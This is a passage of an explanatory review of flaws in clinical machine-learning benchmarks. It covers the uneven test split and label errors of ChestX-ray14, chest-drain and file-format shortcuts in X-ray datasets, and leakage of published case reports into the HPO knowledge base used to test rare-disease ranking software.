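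*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which had 108,948 scans and eight findings, and its later extension to 14. The labels come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases and discarded any that the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure about. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple rule may apply "clear of" only to the first disease. The team therefore wrote rules that follow the grammatical links between words, so that it applies to all three.

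The team tested the labelling software on 2,435 reports from another collection, which people had annotated. Overall, 90% of its labels were correct and it found 91% of those it should have found, but these averages include the many normal reports. It found only 40% of the masses, and 26% of its labels for infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) were wrong. One sample report in the paper describes lungs "clear without infiltrate or effusion", yet the software's labels for it include infiltration. The labels also changed a great deal when the team updated them for ChestX-ray14. The number of scans labelled with effusion rose from 6,331 to 13,307, although the collection had grown by only 3%.

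### From random shuffles to an official split

NIH's notes to the image release list the scans, a file of details such as each patient's number, age and sex, and boxes marking the findings on about 1,000 scans. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018) recount in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* that there was no official split at first, so research groups made their own. Wang and colleagues had split the ChestX-ray8 scans at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

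Splitting the scans in ChestX-ray14 at random can easily put the same patient in both the training and test data, because patients have 3.6 scans each on average. This is a form of leakage, which means that information about the test cases reaches a system before or during the test. Gündel, Grbic and colleagues (2018) criticised several early papers for it in *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks*. The official split, which NIH's team released later, removes this problem by assigning all of a patient's scans to either the training or the test data.

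It is less clear how the team chose the test patients. Neither Gündel and colleagues nor Baltruschat and colleagues give a rule, although both compare results on the official split with results on random ones. One clue in the original paper is that a radiologist had drawn boxes on 983 scans, selected to provide 200 examples of each of eight findings, and Wang and colleagues used the boxes only for testing. If the team also kept all the boxed scans for testing in the official split, every other scan of those patients had to go into the test set too. That would favour patients with disease and patients with many scans, since each scan was another chance of getting a box. This is a guess, but it fits the figures.

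### How the test patients differ

Krones (2026) tabulated the two sides of the split in *From pre-training to downstream performance*. The training column below excludes a validation set of 11,212 scans. The scans per patient and the last column are calculated from Krones's figures.

| | Training | Test | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 24,342 | 2,797 | – |
| Scans | 75,312 | 25,596 | – |
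| Scans per patient | 3.1 | 9.2 | – |
| Mean age | 46.6 | 46.7 | less than 0.01 |
| Female | 44.0% | 41.9% | 0.04 |
| Pneumothorax | 3.0% | 10.4% | 0.30 |
| Effusion | 10.2% | 18.2% | 0.23 |
| Infiltration | 16.0% | 23.9% | 0.20 |
| Consolidation | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.17 |
| Edema | 1.6% | 3.6% | 0.13 |
| Nodule | 5.4% | 6.3% | 0.04 |

The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread within them, which puts years of age and percentages of scans on the same scale. For a characteristic with share $p_{tr}$ in training and $p_{te}$ in the test set, its size is

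$$d=\frac{|p_{te}-p_{tr}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left[p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})+p_{te}(1-p_{te})\right]}}.$$

For pneumothorax, this is 0.074 divided by 0.247, or 0.30. For an average such as age, the standard deviation replaces the square root. Baltruschat and colleagues give a standard deviation of 16.6 years for the whole dataset. Identical groups have a value of 0, and statisticians who compare groups of patients often treat anything above 0.1 as worth examining.

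The split looks well balanced by age and sex, but all 14 findings are more common in the test set, with an average of 1.06 per scan, compared with 0.63 in the training set. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, count 5,302 pneumothorax scans in the whole dataset, of which 2,665 are in the test set. The test set therefore has half of the pneumothorax scans, but only 23% of all scans and 9% of the patients.

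Krones gives sex as a share of patients but each finding as a share of scans. A woman with 40 scans of one persistent pneumothorax would count once towards the percentage of women and 40 times towards the percentage for pneumothorax. The share of test patients who had a pneumothorax could therefore be much lower than 10.4%. The figure for sex may actually be a share of scans too, because Pedersen and colleagues' scan counts also give 41.9% female in the test set, and 44.0% in training and validation combined.

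Chance can't plausibly explain such large differences. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria made 50 random splits of the same dataset, keeping each patient's scans together. They measured how uneven each split was by adding up the differences in prevalence for the 14 findings and halving the total. The most uneven split scored 0.0296. The same calculation on Krones's figures gives 0.22 for the official split, more than seven times as much. The official test set has fewer than half as many patients as theirs, so chance would produce larger differences, but only about one and a half times as large.

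### What the split does to scores

Gündel and colleagues noticed the problem in 2018. Their network had a mean AUROC of 0.807 over the 14 findings on the official split and 0.841 on a patient-level split they proposed as a replacement. Networks from that time are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because they used the same type of network on both splits.

The gap of 0.034 somewhat overstates the new split's advantage. Over several random patient-level splits, the mean AUROC was 0.831, with a standard deviation of 0.019. All of these splits gave higher scores than the official one, but the average gap of 0.024 is only a little more than one standard deviation. On these figures alone, the official split's lower score might be due to chance.

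The results for individual findings make bad luck a much less likely explanation. Baltruschat and colleagues tested another type of network, a ResNet-50, on five random patient-level splits and on the official one. Besides the image, the network received each patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray.

| Finding | Gündel and colleagues: official split | Gündel and colleagues: new split | Baltruschat and colleagues: official split | Baltruschat and colleagues: random splits (s.d.) |
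|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.828 | 0.885 | 0.818 | 0.873 (0.003) |
| Consolidation | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.742 | 0.800 (0.007) |
| Edema | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.842 | 0.889 (0.003) |
| Pneumothorax | 0.846 | 0.872 | 0.819 | 0.859 (0.011) |
| Infiltration | 0.709 | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.700 (0.007) |
| Hernia | 0.896 | 0.941 | 0.916 | 0.896 (0.044) |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.795 | 0.822 |

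For effusion, the AUROC was 0.055 lower on the official split, while the random splits differed by only a few thousandths. Both networks' AUROCs fell by similar amounts on effusion, consolidation and edema, and barely fell on infiltration. Two teams using different networks saw the same pattern, which suggests that the official split itself caused the drops.

The change in a finding's prevalence poorly predicts how much its AUROC falls. Infiltration became much more common, but its AUROC hardly changed. Since prevalence alone does not affect AUROC, the losses must come from some other difference between the training and test scans.

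Hernia is different because only 227 scans in the whole dataset have that label. About 45 of them land in a random test set of 20%, and the AUROC varies a lot depending on which ones. This mattered before the official split existed, when groups announced record scores on their own splits. Baltruschat and colleagues found that their network held the record for two findings if they used its average over the five splits, but for five findings if they used its best split for each. The official split removed this source of variation by giving everyone the same test patients. Those patients were unusual, however, and the ResNet-50's mean AUROC fell by 0.027, more than the whole range between the three network depths that the team tried on the official split (0.785 to 0.806).

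### Why the scores fall

Gündel and colleagues suggest that repeat scans are the cause. A doctor often orders a follow-up X-ray to answer one question, such as whether a pneumothorax has gone, and the radiologist may not mention an effusion that was already in an earlier report. The labelling software then records no effusion, and a model that correctly detects one is marked wrong. The test set has three times as many scans per patient, so it would have more of these missing labels.

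This explanation is sensible, but the team did not test it. They could have asked radiologists to relabel some of the follow-up scans, or scored the network on each patient's first scan only.

Some arithmetic shows how much the explanation has to carry. Suppose that a share $u$ of the scans labelled free of a finding actually show it, and that the model scores them just as it scores the correctly labelled ill ones. Comparing one of them with a labelled case is then a coin toss, so

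$$\text{observed AUROC}=(1-u)\times\text{true AUROC}+\frac{u}{2}.$$

Missing labels alone would lower Gündel and colleagues' AUROC for consolidation from 0.806 to 0.745 only if $u$ were about 20%. Unlabelled cases of consolidation would then make up more than 18% of all test scans, while only 7.1% have the label. Radiologists may sometimes call the same shadow an infiltration, so many labels could be missing, but this is a lot to assume without checking any scans.

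Case mix could also lower AUROC, even if every label is right. Test scans without an effusion are more likely than training scans without one to show another disease, and a lung clouded by consolidation is harder to tell from one with an effusion than a clear lung is. Effusion, consolidation and edema all make parts of the lung look white, which might be why their AUROC fell so much, though infiltration does too and its AUROC hardly changed.

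Another possible cause is that networks trained on the official split had fewer pneumothorax scans to learn from. So many of these scans went into the official test set that the official training set has only about 2,260, whereas a random 70% of the dataset would have about 3,700. Gündel and colleagues changed the training and test patients together, as did Baltruschat and colleagues, so neither experiment can separate these causes.

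In a footnote, Krones reports that a model trained on the official training set had an AUROC about 3.5 percentage points higher on the validation scans than on the test scans. By subtraction, the validation set has 3,666 patients with 3.1 scans each, the same rate as in training. A shortage of training examples cannot explain the gap, because both scores come from the same type of model trained on the same scans. Developers often use validation scans to decide when to stop training, which can raise the validation score slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the test patients or their labels. Krones attributes it to the difference in distributions.

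Better labels are needed to decide between missing labels and a harder case mix, and some now exist. Google Cloud describes expert labels for four findings, including pneumothorax. Three radiologists labeled each scan and reviewed any disagreements. If a model's AUROC on these scans rose to the level of the random splits once the expert labels replaced the software's, that would support Gündel and colleagues' explanation that labels are missing. If it stayed low, case mix would be the better explanation.

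### Chest drains

A high score for pneumothorax can be misleading for a reason unrelated to the split. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube, called a drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. Many ChestX-ray14 scans with a pneumothorax label show patients who already have a drain. A network can learn to detect the drain, which is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being evidence of the disease. An alarm would be most useful for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, and these patients have no drain.

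Baltruschat and colleagues looked for this with Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. They printed two test scans, one with the colour over the pneumothorax and the other with it over the drain. They regard this as proof of a concern that the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner raised in 2017. The scans show that the network can respond to a drain, but two examples aren't enough to tell how often it does.

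Later figures suggest that chest drains affect measured performance a good deal. Pedersen and colleagues report that 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax scans in the official test set, or 63%, show a drain. They also cite a study in which a network trained on the dataset had an AUROC of 0.940 on scans with drains and 0.770 on those without. If both figures were calculated against the same group of healthy patients, the network's AUROC would be about 0.88 on a test set where 63% of pneumothorax scans show a drain. A hospital that bought the program to catch untreated cases, which have no drain, would get an AUROC of about 0.77 instead of the 0.88 it expected.

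In Pedersen and colleagues' experiment, MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and reports from elsewhere, scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap. Measuring this gap requires knowing which scans without a pneumothorax show a drain. People had checked the pneumothorax scans for drains, but for the others the team relied on software, which found a drain in 46% of them. The team then looked at five scans themselves and found drains in three that the software had marked as having none. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that newer models avoid the problem.

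The drains make the pneumothorax score too high as an estimate of how well a program finds untreated cases, while the unusual patients in the official test set make it too low as an estimate of how well the program works on typical patients at the same hospital. The two errors won't necessarily cancel out, because their sizes depend on the model.

### A test set whose makers declared the difference

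An uneven test set can be a reasonable choice if its makers explain it. MIMIC-CXR is a larger collection of chest X-rays, from a hospital in Boston, and its labels also came from software. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe its test set in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. They wanted a radiologist to check the labels, so they selected 687 reports with enough examples of every finding, including the rare ones. Every patient with at least one of these reports went into the test set, along with all their other scans. A random 500 patients became the validation set, and the rest were for training.

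| MIMIC-CXR | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 64,586 | 500 | 293 |
| Scans | 368,960 | 2,991 | 5,159 |
| Scans per patient | 5.7 | 6.0 | 17.6 |
| Patients with a finding | 68.4% | 68.8% | 98.3% |

MIMIC-CXR shows the same pattern as ChestX-ray14, with more disease and about three times as many scans per patient in the test set as in the training set. The imbalance is large, with a standardised mean difference of 0.88 for having any finding. But Johnson and colleagues state that the test set is enriched with findings because of how they sampled it, and they publish the figures. Users can also compare the test set with the random validation set, whose patients closely resemble the training patients.

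Their account also shows how a test set can unintentionally acquire patients with many scans. Selecting reports or scans first and then adding the rest of each patient's record gives someone with 20 reports 20 chances of being included, compared with one chance for someone with a single report. The method will therefore favour people who have been ill for a long time. If NIH's team did the same with the boxed scans, a sentence in the documentation would have been enough to warn users.

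A score on the MIMIC-CXR test set is still not a good estimate for ordinary patients at the Boston hospital, but openness lets users see that they need another estimate and gives them some idea of which way the first may be wrong.

### Choosing a matched split

Researchers can avoid the problem in ChestX-ray14 by dividing the patients again. Chapagai and colleagues did so for their study of how models trained on NIH scans perform at other hospitals. They made 50 random patient-level splits and kept the one with the smallest differences in prevalence, which scored 0.0094 on the measure of unevenness. Its test set has 6,161 patients with an average of 3.5 scans each, compared with 3.7 in training.

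Most of the improvement comes from assigning patients at random. Even the worst of the 50 candidate splits was far more balanced than the official one, so searching for the best is a refinement, useful mainly because it can prevent an unlucky shortage of cases. The team compared only the labels, without looking at how any model performed, so they could not pick a split for giving a good score. However, they could match only what the software had labelled, so drains, severity and labelling errors may still differ between the two sides of the split.

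One reasonable objection to matching is that real hospitals receive patients unlike those a model trained on, so an uneven test set works as a stress test, and a matched one may give false comfort. Chapagai and colleagues' own results partly support this. At the alarm threshold chosen on NIH scans, one network found 42% of edema cases in their matched test set but fewer than 1% at a hospital in Stanford, a drop that the matched score did not reveal.

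I doubt that the official split would have given a much better warning. Its test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, and the same software labelled their scans. It also combines several difficulties, so when a score falls on the official test set, a developer can't tell whether the cause is sicker patients, repeat scans or missing labels, and so doesn't know what to fix. ChestX-ray14 is large enough to provide a matched test set for the basic estimate and several deliberately uneven ones that each test one known difficulty, such as patients with more than ten scans or pneumothorax patients without drains. Developers would still need to test at other hospitals, where scanners and reporting habits may differ.

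Scores on a new split are not comparable with those from years of work on the official one. Researchers already face this problem, because several splits are in use. The documentation of mednet, a software library for medical images, warns that its training and validation lists differ from those published with the original dataset. A score on ChestX-ray14 therefore means little unless the paper also names the split. A team that adopts a matched split can report the official score next to its own, but this requires training the model a second time.

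## Controlled experiments on two clinical benchmarks

The comparisons on ChestX-ray14 changed the training patients and the test patients together, so they could not show which change lowered the scores. In 2026, researchers ran two controlled experiments on clinical benchmarks, each changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. One used X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, where the official test images differ from the training images in a way that nobody had documented. The other used published cases of rare diseases, where the fault was the opposite because the diagnostic software had access to evidence from the same case reports that described the test patients.

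### The Kermany X-rays

The Kermany dataset holds 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged one to five from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. The task is to classify each X-ray as pneumonia or normal. Of the 5,232 training images, 3,883 (74%) show pneumonia, compared with 390 of the 624 test images (62.5%). The release page, Kermany (2018), *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, states that the two sets come from different patients but does not explain how the test patients were chosen. According to *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, two doctors labelled every image, and a third then checked only the test labels.

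In September 2026, researchers published an experiment with nine image classifiers on these X-rays. Eight were well-known networks pretrained on other images, and the ninth was a small network trained from scratch. The researchers removed exact duplicates (26 from the training pool and 6 from the test set) and set aside part of the training pool for validation, keeping all of each child's images in the same set. They also searched the training pool for near-copies of test images and found none at their main similarity threshold, so leakage between the training pool and the test set is unlikely to explain the results below.

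### Telling test images from training images

If the official split were random, it should be impossible to tell from an X-ray whether it is in the training set or the test set. The team checked this with a partition classifier. Debray and colleagues had built theirs from a handful of clinical variables. For X-rays, a trained network first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its shapes and textures. A classifier then learns to predict from these features whether the image is labeled "training" or "test".

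A classifier can memorise the examples it learned from, so the team used cross-validation. They divided the images into parts, fitted the classifier on all parts but one, and used it to predict whether each image in the remaining part came from the benchmark's training or test set. They repeated this until every part had been left out once. The measure is again AUROC, with test images in place of ill patients and training images in place of healthy ones. As a control, the team shuffled the "training" and "test" labels and ran the procedure again. An AUROC well above 0.5 on shuffled labels would have meant that the procedure was faulty.

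The result can also be expressed as a distance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the balanced error, which is the average of the share of training images and the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong. The proxy A-distance is

$$d = 2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

Guessing gives $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ and a distance of 0, and a classifier that is never wrong gives a distance of 2. The measure comes from learning theory, where the distance between two populations helps set a limit on how much worse a model can do on the second than on the first, but it does not predict the actual drop in performance.

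| Comparison | AUROC | Proxy A-distance | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool and official test set, all images | 0.697 | – | – |
| The same, normal images only | 0.898 | 1.226 | 19% |
| The same, pneumonia images only | – | 0.395 | 40% |
| The team's own training and validation sets | 0.542 | 0.117 | 47% |
| Origin labels shuffled | 0.503 | – | – |

(The last column follows from the distances.) The official test images clearly differ from the training images, and the difference in prevalence explains little of this. Normal images make up 37.5% of the test set and 26% of the training pool, so a classifier that was given only the diagnosis and labeled every normal image "test" would have an AUROC of about 0.56. The AUROC is highest when only normal images are compared, and prevalence cannot explain that result.

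The team's own split is a more demanding control than shuffling the labels image by image, because it keeps all of a child's images on the same side of the split. A classifier that recognised a child could therefore infer the side even if there were no broader difference between the two sets. The AUROC of 0.542 suggests that this effect and chance together are small.

A detectable difference can still be harmless. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several ways of detecting shifts, including a classifier of this kind, on standard image benchmarks. They found a shift in the official split of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that many researchers had assumed was randomly divided. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. In another test, they trained on photographs of objects from one 180-degree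 range of angles and tested on photographs from the other. Their methods detected this difference too, but neither shift noticeably reduced the models' accuracy.

To judge whether a shift does harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the images that the partition classifier most confidently assigns to the test side, obtaining correct labels for them, and checking how well the diagnostic model does on them. This would be easy with the Kermany X-rays, which are already labeled. The team's separate results for healthy and ill children, described below, are a rougher version of this check.

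### A classifier that sees no X-ray

The team also trained a classifier on properties of the image files, such as their dimensions and how they were compressed, without giving it the images. These properties contain no anatomy, but they can vary considerably within a dataset. One side of the Kermany images ranges from 127 to 2,713 pixels, according to *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*.

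Within the training pool, the file-only classifier identified which children had pneumonia with a balanced accuracy of 0.992, without using any images of their lungs. The normal and pneumonia images must therefore differ in how they were stored or processed. On the official test set, the same classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.496, no better than chance.

File properties are therefore a shortcut in the training pool, and the official split exposes it. Many researchers have discarded that split. Suppose that one of them pools all 5,856 images and draws a new test set at random. About 89% of the new test images will come from the old training pool, where the files give away the diagnosis. If the file-only rule stayed as accurate on each part as before, its accuracy on the new test set would be about

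$$0.893\times 0.992+0.107\times 0.496\approx 0.94.$$

A hospital could not tell from "94% accurate" that the program had never analyzed an X-ray. Retraining on the pooled images might raise the figure further, because the program could also learn any file patterns in the old test images.

Published papers have re-split the data in two ways. *Pneumonia detection in chest X-ray images using an ensemble of deep learning* pooled all the images for cross-validation and reported an accuracy of 98.8%. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) drew a new test set of 523 images from the training images alone, so they all came from the pool where the shortcut works. A new split made sense because the copy of the dataset on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, has only 16 validation images. For comparison, the network with the highest AUROC in the 2026 experiment was 85.8%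 accurate on the official test set. The models and their training also differ, so the split can't account for the whole gap between 85.8% and 98.8%.

Re-splitting the patients was a good way to fix the uneven test set in ChestX-ray14, but doing the same with the Kermany images would remove the only comparison that reveals the shortcut.

### Whether the networks use the shortcut

The experiment did not show that any network uses the file shortcut. An image network receives only pixels, not the file's properties, and the pictures have usually been resized to the same dimensions first. But resizing and compression can leave traces in the pixels, such as blur in a small picture that has been enlarged, so a network could detect the difference indirectly.

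On the official test set, the best network, ViT-B/16, had an AUROC of 0.974. File properties don't help to classify images in that set, so the network must have learned something from the pictures that carries over to new patients. But at the threshold chosen on the validation images, it also classified about 88 of the 234 healthy children as ill, while missing only one or two of the 390 ill children. These false alarms could occur because the network had partly learned to treat the usual format of normal training images as a sign of health. They could also occur without any shortcut, if the healthy test children had been X-rayed on a different machine or selected differently. Saving every image at the same size and compression, retraining the network, and counting the false alarms again would help to distinguish these explanations.

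The team also mapped which pixels most influenced a network's answers. When the network predicted pneumonia, 34.5% of the influence on average came from outside the child's body, compared with 17.0% when it predicted a normal X-ray. The team based no claim on these maps. They outlined the body using a simple rule based on brightness, and maps of this kind describe a network's behaviour without explaining it.

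The cause of the shift is unknown. One guess is that the test images were exported separately when the third doctor checked their labels, which changed their file properties. The released data neither support this nor rule it out.

Results from other datasets are consistent with the Kermany images containing a signal that other datasets lack. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared five pneumonia X-ray datasets in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*. They used an existing network's features to measure how clearly normal and pneumonia images separate in each dataset. They then trained a model on each dataset and adapted it to each of the others using unlabelled images from the new dataset. The two classes separated most clearly in the Kermany images, but models trained on these images performed worst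 on the other datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.893 for the best training dataset.

The children's ages are unlikely to be the main reason, because the other children's dataset, from rural Bangladesh, was among the best for training, even though three of the five datasets contain adults. A shortcut would explain the Kermany results, but so would a dataset made up mostly of clear-cut cases, from which a model learns little about difficult ones. Hossain and colleagues also found that models trained on datasets with easily separated classes tended to do worse on the other datasets. This is weak evidence because there were five datasets, and without the adaptation step the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

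### Network, training and threshold

Papers that use a benchmark often compare network designs, or architectures. The 2026 experiment compared the effect of architecture with the effects of two other choices. The first was whether to fine-tune all the weights of a pretrained network on the new images or freeze them and train only a final layer on top. The second was whether to set the alarm threshold at the default of 0.5 or at the value that best balanced sensitivity and specificity on the validation images. All scores below are from the official test set, and the last two columns are for fine-tuned networks.

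| Network | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned | Balanced accuracy, default threshold | Balanced accuracy, chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.846 | 0.909 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| VGG-16 | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.738 | 0.801 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.709 | 0.828 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.642 | 0.784 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.679 | 0.775 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.820 |
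| ViT-B/16 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.742 | 0.811 |
| Swin-T | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.809 |

Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.044 on average, and the average gap between any two of the eight fine-tuned architectures is 0.034, so fine-tuning and the choice of architecture seem to matter about equally. The team concludes that fine-tuning matters more, stating that the architectures differ by only 0.026. But the fine-tuned AUROCs run from 0.893 to 0.974, and 0.026 is closer to their standard deviation (about 0.028) than to their range (0.081).

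The evidence for the claim about thresholds is stronger. Moving from the default threshold to the chosen one changed balanced accuracy by an average of 0.090 across all nine networks. At their chosen thresholds, the best and worst of the eight pretrained networks differed by only 0.060.

These choices also determine which network ranks first. Swin-T has the highest AUROC when the networks are frozen, and ViT-B/16 when they are fine-tuned. On balanced accuracy, ViT-B/16 ranks first at the default threshold, but ResNet-50 moves from fourth to first when each network uses the threshold chosen for it. Some of these changes in rank are noise. With only 624 test images, the team could not statistically distinguish most pairs of pretrained networks by AUROC.

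Even the chosen thresholds fit the official test set poorly. They gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.787, while thresholds picked using the test labels gave 0.870. Those labels would not be available in practice, and the team used them only to measure the gap. A third method, which sets the threshold from the unlabelled test images and an assumed prevalence, closed nearly all of the gap by reaching 0.863, but a clinic would need a good estimate of prevalence to use it.

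A change in prevalence alone would not have made these thresholds wrong for balanced accuracy, so the models' output scores must have changed within at least one of the two groups. The pretrained networks detected at least 96% of the ill test children but correctly classified only 56% to 67% of the healthy ones, which suggests that the scores changed for the healthy group. The partition classifier also found the larger difference among normal images. Together, these results are the best evidence that the shift affects the benchmark score, although they don't identify what the shift consists of.

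Recalibration on the validation images hardly helped either. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.172 to 0.169, and the gap grew in 9 of 26 runs.

### Test patients whose case reports are in the knowledge base

The second experiment concerns rare diseases, which often go undiagnosed for five to seven years. Diagnostic software can shorten the search by ranking diseases by how well each one's profile matches the patient's symptoms. Both the symptoms and the profiles use terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of signs, symptoms and test findings arranged from general to specific. HPO also supplies the profiles. Each entry in a profile, such as "seizures" for a particular syndrome, cites its source, often a published case report.

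Test patients come from the same literature. *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes Phenopacket Store, a collection of 6,668 patients with 475 genetic diseases, compiled from 959 publications. A phenopacket is a standard file describing one patient, whereas an HPO profile covers all the symptoms a disease can cause, as *Prenatal phenotyping* explains.

A single report can therefore be a source for both the test question and the knowledge base. Suppose doctors publish the case of a child with a rare syndrome. The benchmark's makers turn the child's symptoms into a test case, and HPO's curators add the same symptoms to the syndrome's profile. The software was never given the child's file, but its knowledge base includes what the doctors learned from the child. This is another form of leakage, and checking for duplicate patients would not find it.

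A look at how such software ranks diseases shows why the effect can be large. One long-established method, Resnik similarity, looks for the most specific concept that each patient symptom shares with a disease profile. Write $IC(a)$ for the information content of a term $a$, which is higher when fewer diseases have that term. For a patient with symptoms $Q$, the score of disease $D$ is

$$s(Q,D)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\max_{d\in D} IC(a_{q,d})}{IC(q)},$$

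where $a_{q,d}$ is the most informative concept that covers both the symptom $q$ and the profile entry $d$. If the profile contains only a related symptom, the shared concept is more general and the fraction is usually below 1. If it contains $q$ itself, the fraction is exactly 1. Once curators have copied all of a child's symptoms into the profile, the correct disease has a perfect score for that child, and only a disease whose profile also covers every symptom can tie with it.

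### Before and after, with and without the report

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, measured the effect using old versions of HPO. They followed 6,503 published cases through six releases between October 2021 and June 2026. For 3,288 of them, they could identify the release that first cited the patient's report. Before scoring anything, they set aside a quarter of the publications for the final test, a total of 991 cases from 154 publications.

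They ranked the diseases for each case under four conditions, using the last release before HPO cited the report and the first release that did, each with and without the report's evidence. The patient's symptoms were the same every time. To remove a report $p$ from a knowledge base $K$, they deleted every entry that cites it:

$$K^{-p}=\{e\in K : p\notin \text{src}(e)\},$$

where $\text{src}(e)$ is the list of publications that entry $e$ cites.

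They scored each ranking by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/10 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it isn't ranked. The mean reciprocal rank averages these values first over the cases in each publication and then over publications, so that a paper with many patients doesn't dominate.

| Knowledge base | Release before the report | Release citing the report |
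|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Report's evidence removed | 0.26 | 0.05 |

To separate the report's effect from everything else that changed in HPO, Ahmed and colleagues used a difference in differences. For each case $i$,

$$\Delta_i=\left(RR_{i}^{\text{complete, after}}-RR_{i}^{\text{complete, before}}\right)-\left(RR_{i}^{\text{removed, after}}-RR_{i}^{\text{removed, before}}\right).$$

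The first bracket is the change due to the report and all other updates, and the second is the change without the report. In this experiment, the earlier release does not cite the report, so there is nothing to remove from it, and the two "before" terms are equal and cancel. $\Delta_i$ is then the difference between the two scores on the later release. If the correct disease ranked first with the report and twentieth without it, $\Delta_i$ would be $1-0.05=0.95$, whatever its earlier rank.

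The average effect was 0.793, with a 95% interval of 0.751 to 0.835. The report's evidence helped in 974 of the 991 cases, made no difference in 17 and did harm in none. Two other ranking methods gave effects in the same direction, 0.427 for IC-cosine and 0.797 for LIRICAL. The methods use different scoring rules and lists of candidate diseases, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

### Ruling out other explanations

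HPO grew between the two releases, and that growth alone might have made the cases easier. Ahmed and colleagues therefore looked at cases from publications of the same period that HPO did not start citing. Scores for those cases rose by only 0.002, compared with 0.582 for the cases whose reports entered HPO.

The researchers also tested whether any new symptoms in a profile would help, even if they did not come from the patient's report. They replaced the real additions with artificial symptoms matched in number, information content, level of detail and organ system. The real additions raised the score by 0.772 more than the artificial ones.

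Deleting the report's evidence only from the correct disease's profile produced nearly the whole effect (0.792), while deleting it only from competing diseases' profiles produced an effect of 0.001. The effect persisted when the researchers kept HPO's hierarchy and the list of candidate diseases fixed, removed duplicate cases, or left out the largest batch of new reports. These controls make it very likely that the patients' own reports caused the jump.

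### Why removing the report lowers the score below its starting point

Removing the report from the later release lowered the score to 0.05, below the score of about 0.26 on the earlier release, before the report was added. This is partly because removing one report does not reverse the other changes between the two releases. Competing diseases had gained entries, and the information content of the terms had changed.

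The removal method is also strict, because it deletes an entry even when another publication supports it. Suppose HPO listed seizures for a disease because of a 2015 report, and in 2024 curators added the test patient's report as a second citation. After the removal, the software can no longer use the link between the disease and seizures, although the 2015 report is still valid evidence. The correct disease can therefore end up with fewer entries in its profile than it had before the test patient's report existed. In some cases, the removal left the profile empty and the case scored zero.

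Reports with several patients cause a similar problem. The test set averages more than six cases per publication, and HPO cites publications rather than individual patients, so removing a report to hide one child's symptoms also removes the evidence from the other children in it. For both reasons, 0.793 may overstate how much the software depends on evidence from the test patient alone.

Ahmed and colleagues addressed the first problem by deleting only entries that cite the test report and no other source. The effect was then 0.372, with a 95% interval of 0.303 to 0.442. They ran this analysis on a smaller group of 868 cases, so the stricter rule may not account for the whole difference between 0.793 and 0.372.

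The historical comparison is the most useful for judging how the software would do on a patient whose case nobody has published. The software scored 0.26 on the same patients before their reports entered HPO and 0.84 afterwards. A benchmark run on the later release would give 0.84, and its users might expect the same performance on new patients.

### What follows for rare-disease benchmarks

A test of this kind favours patients whose reports HPO's curators have already processed. Ahmed and colleagues checked 9,722 links between diseases and symptoms in case reports published up to 2020 and found only 35.5% of them in the 2021 release of HPO. They could partly predict which links HPO included, so the selection was not random. These gaps mean the profiles include much more of the evidence from some published patients than from others, though a missing link is not necessarily a curator's mistake.

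Switching to another knowledge base may not help much. PrimeKG and OpenBioLink, two other collections of medical knowledge, partly reuse HPO, so they can inherit the same leakage. In the experiment, 56% of the links in HPO also appeared in at least one of the two, compared with 5% of the links missing from HPO. Adjusting the scoring to allow for incomplete records did not help either. In a separate test on 230 cases with the source reports removed, the adjusted method scored 0.050 and the unadjusted method scored 0.066.

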